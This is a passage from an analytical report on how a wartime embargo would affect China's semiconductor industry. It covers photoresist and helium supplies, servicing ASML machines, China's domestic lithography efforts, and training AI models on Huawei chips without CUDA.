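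## Imported chemicals, wafers, gases and spare parts

China's chip factories need a steady supply of chemicals, gases and machine parts, many of them from Japan, the United States and Europe. An embargo would stop those deliveries, and the factories would have to rely on their stocks and whatever Chinese suppliers could make.

### What a chip factory uses up

Photoresist comes in grades that match the light source of the printing machine. KrF (krypton fluoride) and ArF (argon fluoride) resists work with deep-ultraviolet lasers, and EUV resist works with extreme-ultraviolet light. SMIC prints its finest patterns with ArF resist.

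| Input | Use | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese supply | How long it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KrF photoresist | printing coarser layers | Japan, US | 5% of demand or less | months |
| ArF photoresist | printing SMIC's finest layers | Japan, US | about 1% or less | 3–6 months by cautious estimates |
| EUV photoresist | printing with EUV machines, which SMIC lacks | Japan | in development | months |
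| 300 mm silicon wafers | base of the chip | Japan, Taiwan, Germany | substantial, but weaker in the best grades | years |
| Photomask blanks | glass plates that carry the pattern | Japan | small for advanced chips | years bare, less with a resist coating |
| Etching and deposition gases | removing and adding thin films | Japan, US, South Korea | varies by gas | usually a year or more |
| Polishing slurries | flattening each layer | US, Japan | growing | about 6–12 months |
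| Helium | cooling wafers, finding leaks | Qatar, Russia | under 15% | weeks as a liquid |
| Parts for foreign machines | replacing what wears out | US, Japan, Netherlands | growing | mostly years |

Self-sufficiency rates are better documented for photoresist than for most other materials, but the figures still vary. TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026) puts China's share in both KrF and ArF below 1 percent. Five companies, four of them Japanese, hold about 85 percent of the world market. TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) reported that China could meet about 5 percent of its KrF demand and relied almost entirely on Japan for ArF. China's 40 percent self-sufficiency target covers resists of all grades, and the country is much stronger in the older ones.

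A shortage of mask blanks would do less immediate harm. One set of masks can print many thousands of wafers, so SMIC could keep making existing designs. It would need new blanks mainly for new designs.

Beijing seems confident about its supply of at least one gas, dichlorosilane, which factories use to deposit thin films of silicon and oxide. Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade. Chan and Yamaguchi (2026) reported in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* that China began in September to demand cash deposits of up to 99.2 percent on Japanese shipments. A government that feared a shortage would be unlikely to make its own factories pay more for the gas.

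### Why shelf life matters

Photoresist is a mixture of resin, solvent and light-sensitive compounds that slowly react in the bottle. As the resist ages, the lines it prints drift from their intended width. Suppose all foreign deliveries to an advanced factory stop on the same day. The factory has a year's stock of wafers, gases and parts, and three months' stock of ArF resist, which keeps for six months after delivery. It uses its oldest resist first.

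- At full speed, the resist runs out after three months, and the factory stops with nine months' worth of everything else in its warehouses.
- At half speed, the resist lasts six months, until the newest bottles expire. The factory still makes only three months' worth of chips.
- Below half speed, some of the resist expires before the factory can use it.

A larger reserve would help only up to a point, because each bottle expires after six months. If the factory kept a year's supply, bottles would expire before they were used. It could keep at most six months' supply in usable condition.

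The six-month shelf life for photoresist is an assumption. The TrendForce article on Japanese exports gives three to six months for high-end resists. MicroChemicals, a German supplier, lists six to nine months for several of its products, though a bottle may have only three months left when it arrives. Kayaku Advanced Materials' *Shelf Life Policy* gives 13 months for many of its resists, but these are used for less demanding work than patterning SMIC's finest layers.

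MicroChemicals advises that cool storage slows the aging of photoresist and that engineers can use it far beyond its expiry date in undemanding processes. In critical processes, they may have to adjust the exposure or the developing time even before that date. A wartime factory would presumably use old resist and accept more faulty chips.

### Whether Chinese resist could fill the gap

AI accelerators need little photoresist. If each wafer takes 50 coats of ArF resist at 2 milliliters a coat, the 27,000 wafers needed for a year's production of Ascend 950s would use about 2,700 liters, or nearly 3 tonnes. High-bandwidth memory would add about 14 tonnes a year, assuming 20 coats on each of the 30,000 wafers a month that CXMT is expected to start for it by the end of 2026.

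Nata Opto-electronic Material, a Chinese producer, can make 50 tonnes of ArF resist a year, according to TrendForce. That would be enough for both if the resist were good enough, but Chinese factories have bought little of it so far. Nata's revenue from ArF resist was just over 10 million yuan in 2024, according to China Daily. The Star's *As Beijing targets Tokyo over Takaichi's Taiwan remarks* (2026) values China's whole photoresist market at 12.3 billion yuan, more than a thousand times as much.

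A rival, Xuzhou B&C Chemical, says its KrF and ArF products have passed tests at leading chip factories and are beginning to sell in larger amounts. But it gives itself five years to mass-produce several core materials for advanced chips. Beijing Kehua already mass-produces KrF resist and makes some of the resins itself, according to an opinion column in the Taiwanese press, 愛傳媒's *大陸不是南韓 日本突襲禁運高階光刻膠無法造成「珍珠港事件」* (2026). The column also says Nata steadily supplies ArF resist to leading Chinese factories. But an embargo would also cut off the special resins and light-sensitive acids that go into ArF resist, which the column says China still imports.

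A new resist must also suit each factory's machines. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times described a domestic KrF resist whose yield plunged in testing because it did not match the temperature of the printing equipment. The columnist expected large-scale substitution in advanced chipmaking to take three to five years.

In wartime, a photoresist that a commercial factory would reject might be good enough for making accelerators, provided it could print the finest layers. Suppose a poor resist doubled the density of fatal defects from 0.2 to 0.4 per square centimeter. The share of good Ascend 950 dies would fall from 45 to 20 percent under the yield formula used earlier, and Huawei would need 2.2 times as many wafers to make the same number of chips. It could get those wafers if the government took capacity away from phone chips.

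Chinese companies also make other materials. National Silicon Industry Group and Xi'an Eswin make 300 mm wafers, Anji Microelectronics makes polishing slurries, and Peric Special Gases makes etching and deposition gases. Because wafers keep for years, a factory could also buy a large reserve before a war.

### Japan's controls on South Korea, and the rumors about China

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labor, Japan began requiring individual licenses for exports of three chip and display materials to South Korea: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide. According to 愛傳媒, Samsung, SK Hynix and LG used up their stocks within three months. But their factories kept running because Japan still granted licenses and Samsung found some resist in Belgium.

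South Korea found substitutes for some materials faster than for others. Soulbrain had expanded its output of high-purity hydrofluoric acid by January 2020, and SK Materials began to mass-produce the gas form that June. EUV resist took much longer, and a version by Dongjin Semichem passed Samsung's tests only at the end of 2021. Finding these substitutes took between half a year and two and a half years. During that time, South Korea could still buy machines, raw materials and technical help from Japan and other countries. China would have much less help in a war, but it has had years of warning and mostly needs ArF resist, an older technology than EUV.

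Rumors of a Japanese cutoff have alarmed Chinese commentators twice since Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested in November 2025 that Japan might intervene in a war over Taiwan. That winter, Taiwanese media reported that Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka had paused shipments of ArF photoresist to some Chinese factories. TrendForce noted that the Japanese government had announced no ban, and that the story may have started when Shin-Etsu, short of capacity for KrF photoresist, limited sales to smaller customers. It also cited a report that SMIC's efficiency fell by about 20 percent when Shin-Etsu paused supplies in 2021.

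In June 2026, an article on the Chinese site NetEase claimed that four Japanese companies had stopped taking new orders for ArF and EUV resist. It put first-quarter resist imports from Japan at 111 tons, down 95 percent. Asia Times found no confirmation from Tokyo or the companies. A column in 愛傳媒 cited Chinese customs data showing 21,100 tonnes of imports from January to May, slightly up from a year earlier. The two figures are so far apart that they probably cover different products. The column still said that new ArF orders had fallen almost to zero because Japan had tightened licensing.

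SMIC's factories were nearly full in the second quarter of 2026, which makes a complete cutoff of Japanese ArF photoresist unlikely. If deliveries had stopped in late 2025, SMIC's stocks would have expired by the summer. Either enough Japanese resist was still arriving, or Chinese resist was already working better than the published shares imply.

### The helium shortage of 2026

Iranian strikes on March 18 shut down Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex, which produced about a third of the world's helium. Chip factories have no good substitute for helium, and suppliers ship it as a liquid that gradually boils away. *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility* (Kara, 2026) reported that containers stuck at Hormuz had to vent their helium before they could reach Asia.

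China imports well over 85 percent of its helium and has no state reserve, according to Trivium China's *Beyond export controls*. Trivium estimated that leading chipmakers elsewhere in Asia might have enough helium for six months, while Chinese factories, especially smaller ones, could run out in weeks. The price of the purest grade in China more than doubled.

Forecasters disagreed about how bad the shortage would be. The helium consultant Phil Kornbluth told Scientific American that an earlier surplus would offset half of the lost capacity, leaving the world about 15 percent short. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, expected almost no effect on chip sales because supply managers had coped well in the past. Executives said the shortage had begun to affect some production (*Helium Shipment Disruption Begins Impacting Chip Production*). But the high second-quarter output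 of SMIC, China's main chipmaker, suggests that it got the helium it needed.

China would probably get enough helium for chipmaking in a blockade. Russia supplied 40 percent of China's helium imports in 2025 and could send it overland. Russian imports and domestic production together meet a little under half of China's normal use. Chipmaking uses 20 to 25 percent of helium worldwide, so if the share in China is similar, the remaining supply would be about twice what its chip factories need. The government would have to put chipmakers ahead of some other users, including hospitals with MRI scanners and the armed forces.

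### Spare parts and service engineers

Chipmaking machines constantly wear out parts. For example, hot, corrosive gases eat away the inside of an etching chamber. According to TrendForce, factories also rely on the machines' makers for calibration, software updates and repairs. Chinese factories can stock spare parts, but some faults need the manufacturer's engineers.

In October 2022, new American rules barred US citizens and companies from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a license. KLA and Lam Research withdrew dozens of support staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes storage chips, and paused upgrades to its machines, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*. The Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut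 Off China's YMTC*.

McGuire (2025) told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that SMIC's most advanced plant had kept operating, expanded its capacity and improved its yields despite American export controls. He argued that companies from allied countries had helped by continuing to sell and maintain machines for such plants and by keeping staff on site at SMIC and Huawei. This explanation is plausible, though it suits his case for stricter controls in those countries. The American rules also had gaps. SemiAnalysis found that some American companies could still legally sell and service machines made in countries such as Malaysia, as long as no Americans took part.

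Chinese companies also learned to make parts. Naura, the country's largest maker of chip equipment, developed electrostatic chucks, which hold wafers in place, to replace worn ones in Lam's machines, according to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). An executive quoted by KrASIA said factories took consumable parts from one machine to repair another. This can work only for a while, because each repair leaves fewer complete machines.

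Since then, Beijing has pushed factories toward Chinese machines. Reuters reported that chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity must show that at least half of the equipment will be domestic. The rule is unpublished, and officials relax it for advanced lines. Chinese machines made up 35 percent of the equipment in use in 2025, and more than 40 percent of the etching and deposition equipment (van Gerven, 2026, *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*). Naura's etching machines were already running on SMIC's 14 nm lines and being tested on a 7 nm line.

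Chinese factories have coped without American engineers while Japanese and Dutch companies kept supplying and servicing machines. A wartime embargo would end that help too. Cleaning and etching machines would probably keep working longest, because China makes the most replacements for them. Lithography machines would be the hardest to maintain, and McGuire doubts China could keep its existing ones running without ASML.

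### What a long stoppage would do to China's chip stock

Even a severe interruption would shrink the stock of accelerators slowly. Suppose China has 1.8 million H100e when a war begins, and its factories normally add 500,000 a year. They make 250,000 in the first year before materials run out, none in the second, and 250,000 in the third using Chinese materials. China would then have 1.8 to 2.0 million H100e after three years, depending on how fast the old chips failed. If the factories never restarted, it would have about 1.6 to 1.8 million.

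Running present models during a three-year war would therefore hardly depend on photoresist, but growth in computing capacity would depend on it heavily, since uninterrupted production would have left China with 2.7 to 3.0 million H100e.

### China's hold over minerals

China can also cut off supplies to its opponents. It produces most of the world's rare earths, gallium, germanium and tungsten. Gallium goes into radar and power chips, germanium into infrared optics, and the rare earth yttrium into protective coatings for chipmaking machines. More than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy originate in China, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

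Beijing has already used this leverage against Japan. In January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods that might strengthen Japan's armed forces. China exported no tungsten powder or tungsten carbide to Japan from February to April, according to TrendForce's *China's Tungsten Carbide and Powder Exports to Japan Reportedly Drop to Zero* (2026). PR Times' *German Media* (2026) reported that gallium shipments had also largely stopped, and Heinlein's *Targeted cut* (2026) reported the same of germanium.

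The tungsten cutoff disrupted the supply of tungsten hexafluoride, a gas chipmakers use to form tiny metal connections inside logic and memory chips. By June its price had tripled in a year, according to Ma (2026) in *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?* Heinlein expected Japan's two producers, which supplied about a quarter of the world's output, to stop production on July 1, about six months after the restrictions began.

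Still, the pressure doesn't seem to have changed Japan's policy on Taiwan, and it would be less useful after a war began. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that goods without substitutes can deter a war because both sides expect to need them later. Once the embargo started, China could no longer prevent it by threatening to withhold minerals, and it would have little left to withhold from Japan. Minerals also keep for years, so the United States and Japan can prepare for a cutoff by building large stockpiles, which China cannot do with photoresist.

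China could still slow its opponents' chip production by withholding minerals, which would help it keep up with American AI but would not restart any Chinese factories. Minerals might be more useful for bargaining with countries that had not fully joined the embargo. Beijing kept supplying tungsten to South Korea while it cut off Japan, and its rare-earth exports to the Netherlands rose 121.4 percent as of June, according to TrendForce. In a war, it could offer both countries continued supplies in return for Korean photoresist or Dutch maintenance. Washington would press them hard to refuse, and South Korea depends on American troops for its defense.

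## Chinese lithography machines made without ASML

Lithography machines, which print the circuits on a wafer, would be the hardest equipment in a chip factory for China to replace. ASML holds 98.7 percent of the market for immersion DUV machines, the kind SMIC relies on, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. ASML is also the only commercial maker of the more advanced EUV machines. Under an embargo, Chinese factories would have to maintain their ASML machines without ASML's help, and China would eventually need machines of its own.

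### How small a machine can print

A lithography machine projects a shrunken image of a pattern onto a wafer coated with photoresist. A formula gives the finest parallel lines it can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k1 · λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, or roughly the width of a line. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. It cannot exceed 1 in air, so immersion machines put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The factor k1 covers whatever engineers can gain from the mask, the lighting and the resist, and it cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. With typical values:

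- An immersion DUV machine reaches 0.28 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 = 40 nm.
- An EUV machine reaches 0.32 × 13.5 nm ÷ 0.33 = 13 nm.

Names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm" refer to generations of chips and no longer match the size of anything on them. The finest wiring typically has a half-pitch of about 20 nm in a 7 nm chip and about 15 nm in a 5 nm chip, both too fine to print with a single DUV exposure.

Chipmakers get around this limit by making a dense layer in stages. They can print every second line, etch it, and then print the missing lines in a second exposure, which cuts the half-pitch from 40 to 20 nm. Or they can print one set of lines, coat the sides of each with a thin film, and remove the originals, which leaves two lines of film for each line printed. Repeating the second method brings the half-pitch down to 10 nm, but it makes only regular stripes, which chipmakers must cut into useful wires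 with further exposures.

SMIC used such methods to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor on its N+3 process, as TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) found by taking the chip apart. Each extra exposure has a price:

- **Time.** ASML's best immersion machines expose 330 wafers an hour. If a layer needs three exposures, the same machine finishes only 110 wafers an hour, and each exposure needs its own coating and developing.
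- **Alignment.** Suppose that the lines and the gaps between them are both 20 nm wide. ASML's best immersion machines place one pattern on another to within 2.5 nm, so a gap might shrink to 17.5 nm. An error of 15 nm would leave a gap of 5 nm, and some wires would probably touch.
- **Yield.** If every extra pass ruined 1 percent of the dies, 20 extra passes would leave 82 percent of them. At 2 percent a pass, only 67 percent would survive.

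TechInsights expected these problems to cause low yields on large data center chips. Huawei mass-produces the Ascend 950 on N+3 anyway, with much smaller dies than the 910C had.

### Keeping the ASML machines running

China had imported about 343 ASML immersion machines by early 2026, according to an estimate in Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026). About 270 were NXT:1980i machines, which can make 7 nm chips. Another 28 were newer and about 45 were older. The estimate counts imports, so some of these machines may no longer work.

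Engineers have to recalibrate ASML's machines regularly because tiny drifts spoil the alignment. Parts of the laser, the lens system and the stage that carries the wafer also have to be replaced at fixed intervals. The lasers come from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought in 2013, and the lenses from the German company Zeiss. The other big maker of these lasers, Gigaphoton, is Japanese. Huxiu reports that Chinese factories still depend heavily on ASML to repair the machines' core modules.

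ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says that the machines would keep running if his engineers left, because other technicians would soon take over the repairs. McGuire's congressional testimony was much more pessimistic. Fouquet has a commercial reason to play down what a service ban would achieve, because Bank of America estimated that a full ban on immersion sales and servicing in China would cost ASML 14 to 15 percent of its revenue. But some evidence supports him. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that Chinese factories already use outside engineers and gray-market parts to keep older ASML machines going.

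AI accelerators also need surprisingly few of these machines. Suppose that a machine exposes 200 wafers an hour and works 60 percent of the time, which comes to about 1.05 million exposures a year. If a logic wafer needs 50 exposures and a memory wafer 20, in line with the resist estimate above, then:

- A year's Ascend 950s, on 27,000 logic wafers, need 1.35 million exposures.
- High-bandwidth memory, at 30,000 wafers a month, needs 7.2 million.
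- The total is about 8.6 million exposures, or the work of eight or nine machines.

A real factory would keep spares and reserve some machines for particular layers, but even three times as many machines would be only about 7 percent of China's imports. If all 343 machines worked at the start of a war and half of those remaining broke down permanently each year, 43 would still be running after three years. At the same output per machine, making 60,000 advanced wafers a month, the higher estimate of SMIC's entire capacity, would take about 34 machines.

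Technicians could also take parts from broken machines, which is easier because nearly four-fifths of the machines are the same model. This would not help for long with parts that wear out in every machine at about the same time, such as the laser's discharge chamber. A machine that still ran but had lost its accuracy would be of little use for N+3, although it could print coarser layers.

Pham and Scholten argue that an advanced chip factory cannot function if it loses any one of its main foreign suppliers. But if it lost its supplier of lithography machines, output would probably fall over years, and the state could decide which chips to give up first.

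China may have to manage without ASML's engineers even in peacetime. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban companies from selling immersion machines to China or servicing those already there, including through remote help and software updates. If the Netherlands and Japan did not adopt matching rules within 150 days, the US could apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. Congress may attach the bill to the annual defense policy act, with votes likely around mid-December. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. The Dutch government has formally rejected the bill, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

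If the ban takes effect, Chinese factories will have a hard few years, but they will also have to train repair crews and find parts suppliers before any war. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, who also has sales to protect, argued in October that the act would speed up China's development of rival machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

### Chinese DUV machines

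CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that SMIC made China's 7 nm chips on ASML machines it had stockpiled before export restrictions took effect. The chips therefore don't prove that China can do without ASML. Chinese immersion machines have a much shorter record than ASML's.

**Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE)** has worked on lithography since 2002. Its most advanced product on sale is the SSA600, a dry machine for 90 nm chips, and few factories have bought it. In 2023 the company announced an immersion machine for 28 nm chips, the SSA/800, but according to Tom's Hardware no factory has used it. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract for a machine that prints 110 nm features and aligns them to within 15 nm, which is far from what advanced chips need. In November 2026 it showed a new generation of machines and claimed that more than 90 percent of the key components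 in the models for chip factories were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026).

**Yuliangsheng**, a Shanghai start-up, belongs to the same group as SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine, which the newspaper compared with an ASML model from 2008. SMIC hoped to use it on production lines from 2027.

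**Aishengna**, a state-owned company that Shanghai investors set up in 2023, has absorbed teams from both. In July 2026, Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified it as the maker of China's first production series of immersion machines. The plan was for about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the company had already delivered the first five and that factories were testing them.

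The Aishengna machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class chips with single exposures and can reach 7 nm with repeated exposures. But as of August nobody had shown it in public or disclosed its speed and alignment accuracy, and repeated exposures depend on accurate alignment. JP Morgan's analysts similarly told investors that building a handful of machines does little to show that they can print thousands of wafers reliably.

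If the machines work, even slow ones would be useful in a war. If each one exposed 100 wafers an hour and ran 40 percent of the time, it would do about a third of the work assumed for an ASML machine. The 25 planned for 2026 and 2027 could then make 8.8 million exposures a year, roughly what the accelerators and their memory need. Production is vulnerable to shortages of parts, however. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components still come from Japan, and that delays at the Japanese suppliers have held output to five machines this year. An embargo would cut off those suppliers altogether. Even if SMEE's claim of 90 percent is true, the machines can't run without the remaining tenth of their key components.

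### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

*Exclusive-How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* (Potkin, December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had reverse-engineered the company's designs, and Huawei coordinated thousands of engineers across the country. The team finished the prototype in early 2025, and it produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip when the article appeared. Beijing wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. According to Tom's Hardware, the prototype had still not exposed a wafer by August 2026.

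Three subsystems are especially hard to copy.

In an EUV light source, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns them into a plasma that emits EUV light. More power shortens exposures. ASML's sources deliver about 600 watts, and a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex demonstrated a source with just over 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. If nothing else changed, an exposure would take six times as long with Harbin's source as with ASML's, and 40 times as long with Langdao's. Langdao says 90 percent of its source's components are Chinese and expects to commercialize it in three to five years. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names power and long-term stability as the main obstacles.

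Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine steers it with mirrors, each of which reflects at most about 70 percent. After ten mirrors, less than 3 percent of the light is left. If Chinese mirrors reflected 65 percent each, about half as much would reach the wafer. Zeiss takes months to make a mirror. Potkin's sources blamed optics for most of the prototype's lag, though an institute in Changchun had made optics good enough to get it working.

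**The stages** carry the wafer and the mask. They have to move fast and stop within a few nanometers of the right place, thousands of times an hour. Little is known about China's progress on EUV stages. Its immersion machines need similar accuracy, so Aishengna's unpublished alignment figures would also help in judging that progress.

According to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, American officials suspected in June 2026 that a complete ASML EUV machine had reached China, but ASML called this impossible. One machine would give the Shenzhen team a lot to copy, but it would not enable China to make mirrors in quantity.

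### When Chinese machines might be ready

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with EUV machines appeared in 2019. If China also took 18 years from its 2025 prototype, its first commercial EUV chips would appear in 2043. But Chinese engineers can skip some of ASML's dead ends, such as the xenon it tried as fuel for its light source before settling on tin.

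AI Futures Project used ASML's history more systematically, with two methods. The first adds the number of years the world industry needed to the date China began. For EUV, it adds 23 years (from the start of an American research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020) to a Chinese start in 2015 or 2021. The second matches China's latest machine to an old ASML one and counts the years from that machine to later milestones. AI Futures Project judged Yuliangsheng's machine to be about level with ASML's machines of 2007, which came 8 years before a 7 nm-capable model and 11 years before large-scale 7 nm production.

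Forecasts from other people are often for an easier milestone, such as a few working chips:

| Who | DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing's goal, reported by Potkin | | working chips by 2028 |
| People close to the Shenzhen project | | working chips by 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | fully Chinese machines by 2030 | pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| Epoch AI | advanced machines probably after 2030 | the same |
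| AI Futures Project's base rates | large-scale 7 nm production in 2032–2038 | large-scale 5 nm production in 2037–2044 |

Korean specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspected that Beijing publicized prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls were pointless.

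The DUV base rate probably gives too late a date for judging a war. TSMC started 7 nm production in 2018 because its customers were ready for 7 nm chips then, so part of the long wait was due to market timing. The forecast is also for large-scale commercial production, while a government at war could accept machines that lose money. A few Chinese immersion machines could be printing useful wafers before 2030, which would be consistent with Epoch AI's judgment if they were still too few or too crude to replace ASML's. The EUV base rate deserves more weight because ASML spent most of those years trying to finish its machine, with financial help from Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

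### Whether a war would speed the work

War would give Chinese toolmakers the customers they have lacked. Chipmakers have avoided domestic lithography machines because ASML's produce more good wafers, and a Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate" one. Toolmakers need access to chipmakers' factories because most faults show up only when a machine runs real wafers. ASML and TSMC worked so closely on EUV that a TSMC director called them "one team". If SMIC could no longer buy ASML machines, it would have a strong reason to work with Aishengna in the same way, but testing would use wafers and factory time that the state also wanted for production.

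Extra money would probably matter less, because the latest round of China's national chip fund has $47.5 billion and officials are already directing it toward lithography and chip design software. Chinese AI models could help with the millions of lines of code that an EUV machine needs, but they couldn't shorten the months it takes to polish a mirror.

Losing foreign parts would cause problems immediately. Besides Aishengna's Japanese components, the Shenzhen prototype uses parts from old ASML machines and restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. In a war, repair crews would want the same old ASML parts to keep production machines running. Former ASML engineers already in China could keep working, but recruiting more would be difficult.

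A war would probably bring Chinese DUV machines into production sooner but reduce the number China could build in the first year or two. It would do little for EUV. Even the 2030 date is for working chips from a prototype, so a war that began soon and lasted three years would probably end before EUV added anything to China's stock of accelerators. Without EUV, SMIC would be stuck at roughly the 5 nm class, while TSMC, if its factories survived the war, could keep making denser chips for Nvidia.

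## Training on Chinese chips without CUDA or Western software support

Without EUV machines, Chinese laboratories would have to rely during a long war on the chips they already had and whatever SMIC could add. Chinese chips supply about half of the computing power in China, and their share would grow as Nvidia's chips wore out. The argument's fifth premise is that laboratories cannot train frontier models on Chinese chips, largely because of the software.

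### From a model to a chip

Researchers usually describe a model in PyTorch, an open-source framework that began at Meta. PyTorch breaks the model into operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. For each operation, the chip needs a kernel, a small program written for that type of chip. A compiler translates the kernel into the chip's instructions, and a communication library passes results between chips.

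| Layer | On Nvidia chips | On Huawei chips |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch with an adapter, or Huawei's MindSpore |
| Ready-made kernels | cuDNN and other CUDA libraries | CANN's operator library |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Serving a finished model | vLLM | vLLM with a Huawei plug-in |

A generation of developers learned on Nvidia's platform, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025). CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, appeared more than a decade after it. Blablová and Rahman report in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025) that developers often call CANN unstable and badly documented.

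*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes moving two systems built on DeepSeek's V4 Flash to a server with 16 Ascend 910s. Although the same PyTorch code in principle runs on both kinds of chip, Yu had to make twelve changes to the source code of Huawei's plug-in. One defect merged data streams that should have stayed separate, which corrupted the model's output without any error message. Under sustained load, the chips sometimes faulted and stopped the program. Yu also switched off several features that would have made the system faster, because they gave wrong results or crashed. After these changes, the vision model did at least as well on two standard tests as it had on its original software.

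Yu only ran finished models on one server. Training is harder because many servers have to exchange results at every step. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes post-training DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on Huawei's 910C. With the published open-source settings, the chips used 11.67 percent of their theoretical arithmetic capacity for useful work on the model. Communication took up 52 percent of the time the chips spent running kernels. The kernels for sparse attention, which reads only the relevant parts of a long text, left the arithmetic units mostly idle while fetching data.

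The team divided the model differently among the chips and rewrote the slowest kernels, partly with an AI agent it had built for this. Utilization rose to 34.22 percent. A laboratory that kept the original settings would have needed nearly three times as many chips to finish in the same time. But the project was small. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported that the Shenzhen government put such a cluster at 1,000 chips.

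Analysts disagree about how good Huawei's software has become. Epoch AI thinks CANN is still years behind CUDA, while Shan and Patel call Huawei's ecosystem mature. They probably disagree partly because they have different users in mind. DeepSeek, unlike most companies, employs engineers who write their own kernels. But on September 30 it released Ascend versions of its tools for matrix multiplication, attention and communication, which other laboratories can now copy. Several of the tools use TileLang, a language for writing kernels that can run on more than one maker's chips. The hardware is also getting easier to program. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that the Ascend 950PR's design is closer to CUDA than its predecessors' were.

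### What an embargo could take away

Nvidia could stop helping Chinese customers and sending them new versions of CUDA, but the installed versions would keep working. New versions matter most for new chips, which China would no longer be getting. Security is a more lasting problem, because parts of CUDA are closed source. Chinese engineers would have trouble fixing flaws in those parts, and American intelligence agencies would be looking for them.

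Chinese developers would also lose online services run by American companies, including Microsoft's GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Both have to obey American sanctions. In 2019, for example, GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea. But developers would keep the code they had already downloaded. Copying a project from GitHub usually copies its whole history too, so Chinese companies and universities already have PyTorch. For sharing models, they have ModelScope, which Alibaba runs.

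Open-source licenses would hardly restrict Chinese laboratories. PyTorch's license lets anyone use and change the code, and it does not expire. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* model and DeepSeek's inference software carry similar licenses. The US government could forbid Americans to send updates to China, but it could not make a Chinese laboratory delete its copies, and no Chinese court would enforce such an order.

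Future improvements would be harder to replace. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that Huawei contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM so that it can support its chips without maintaining the whole program. If the foreign maintainers stopped accepting Huawei's changes, its engineers would have to adapt every new version themselves. They could still get the new versions through a third country as long as the code stayed public. The Chinese and Western versions would diverge over the years, which would be a nuisance for companies with foreign customers but matter less to a wartime industry serving its own country.

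### The training record

Until recently, Chinese laboratories rarely trained on Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 percent of them on Western hardware. iFlytek's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024, was the first language model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware.

In the best-known failure, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

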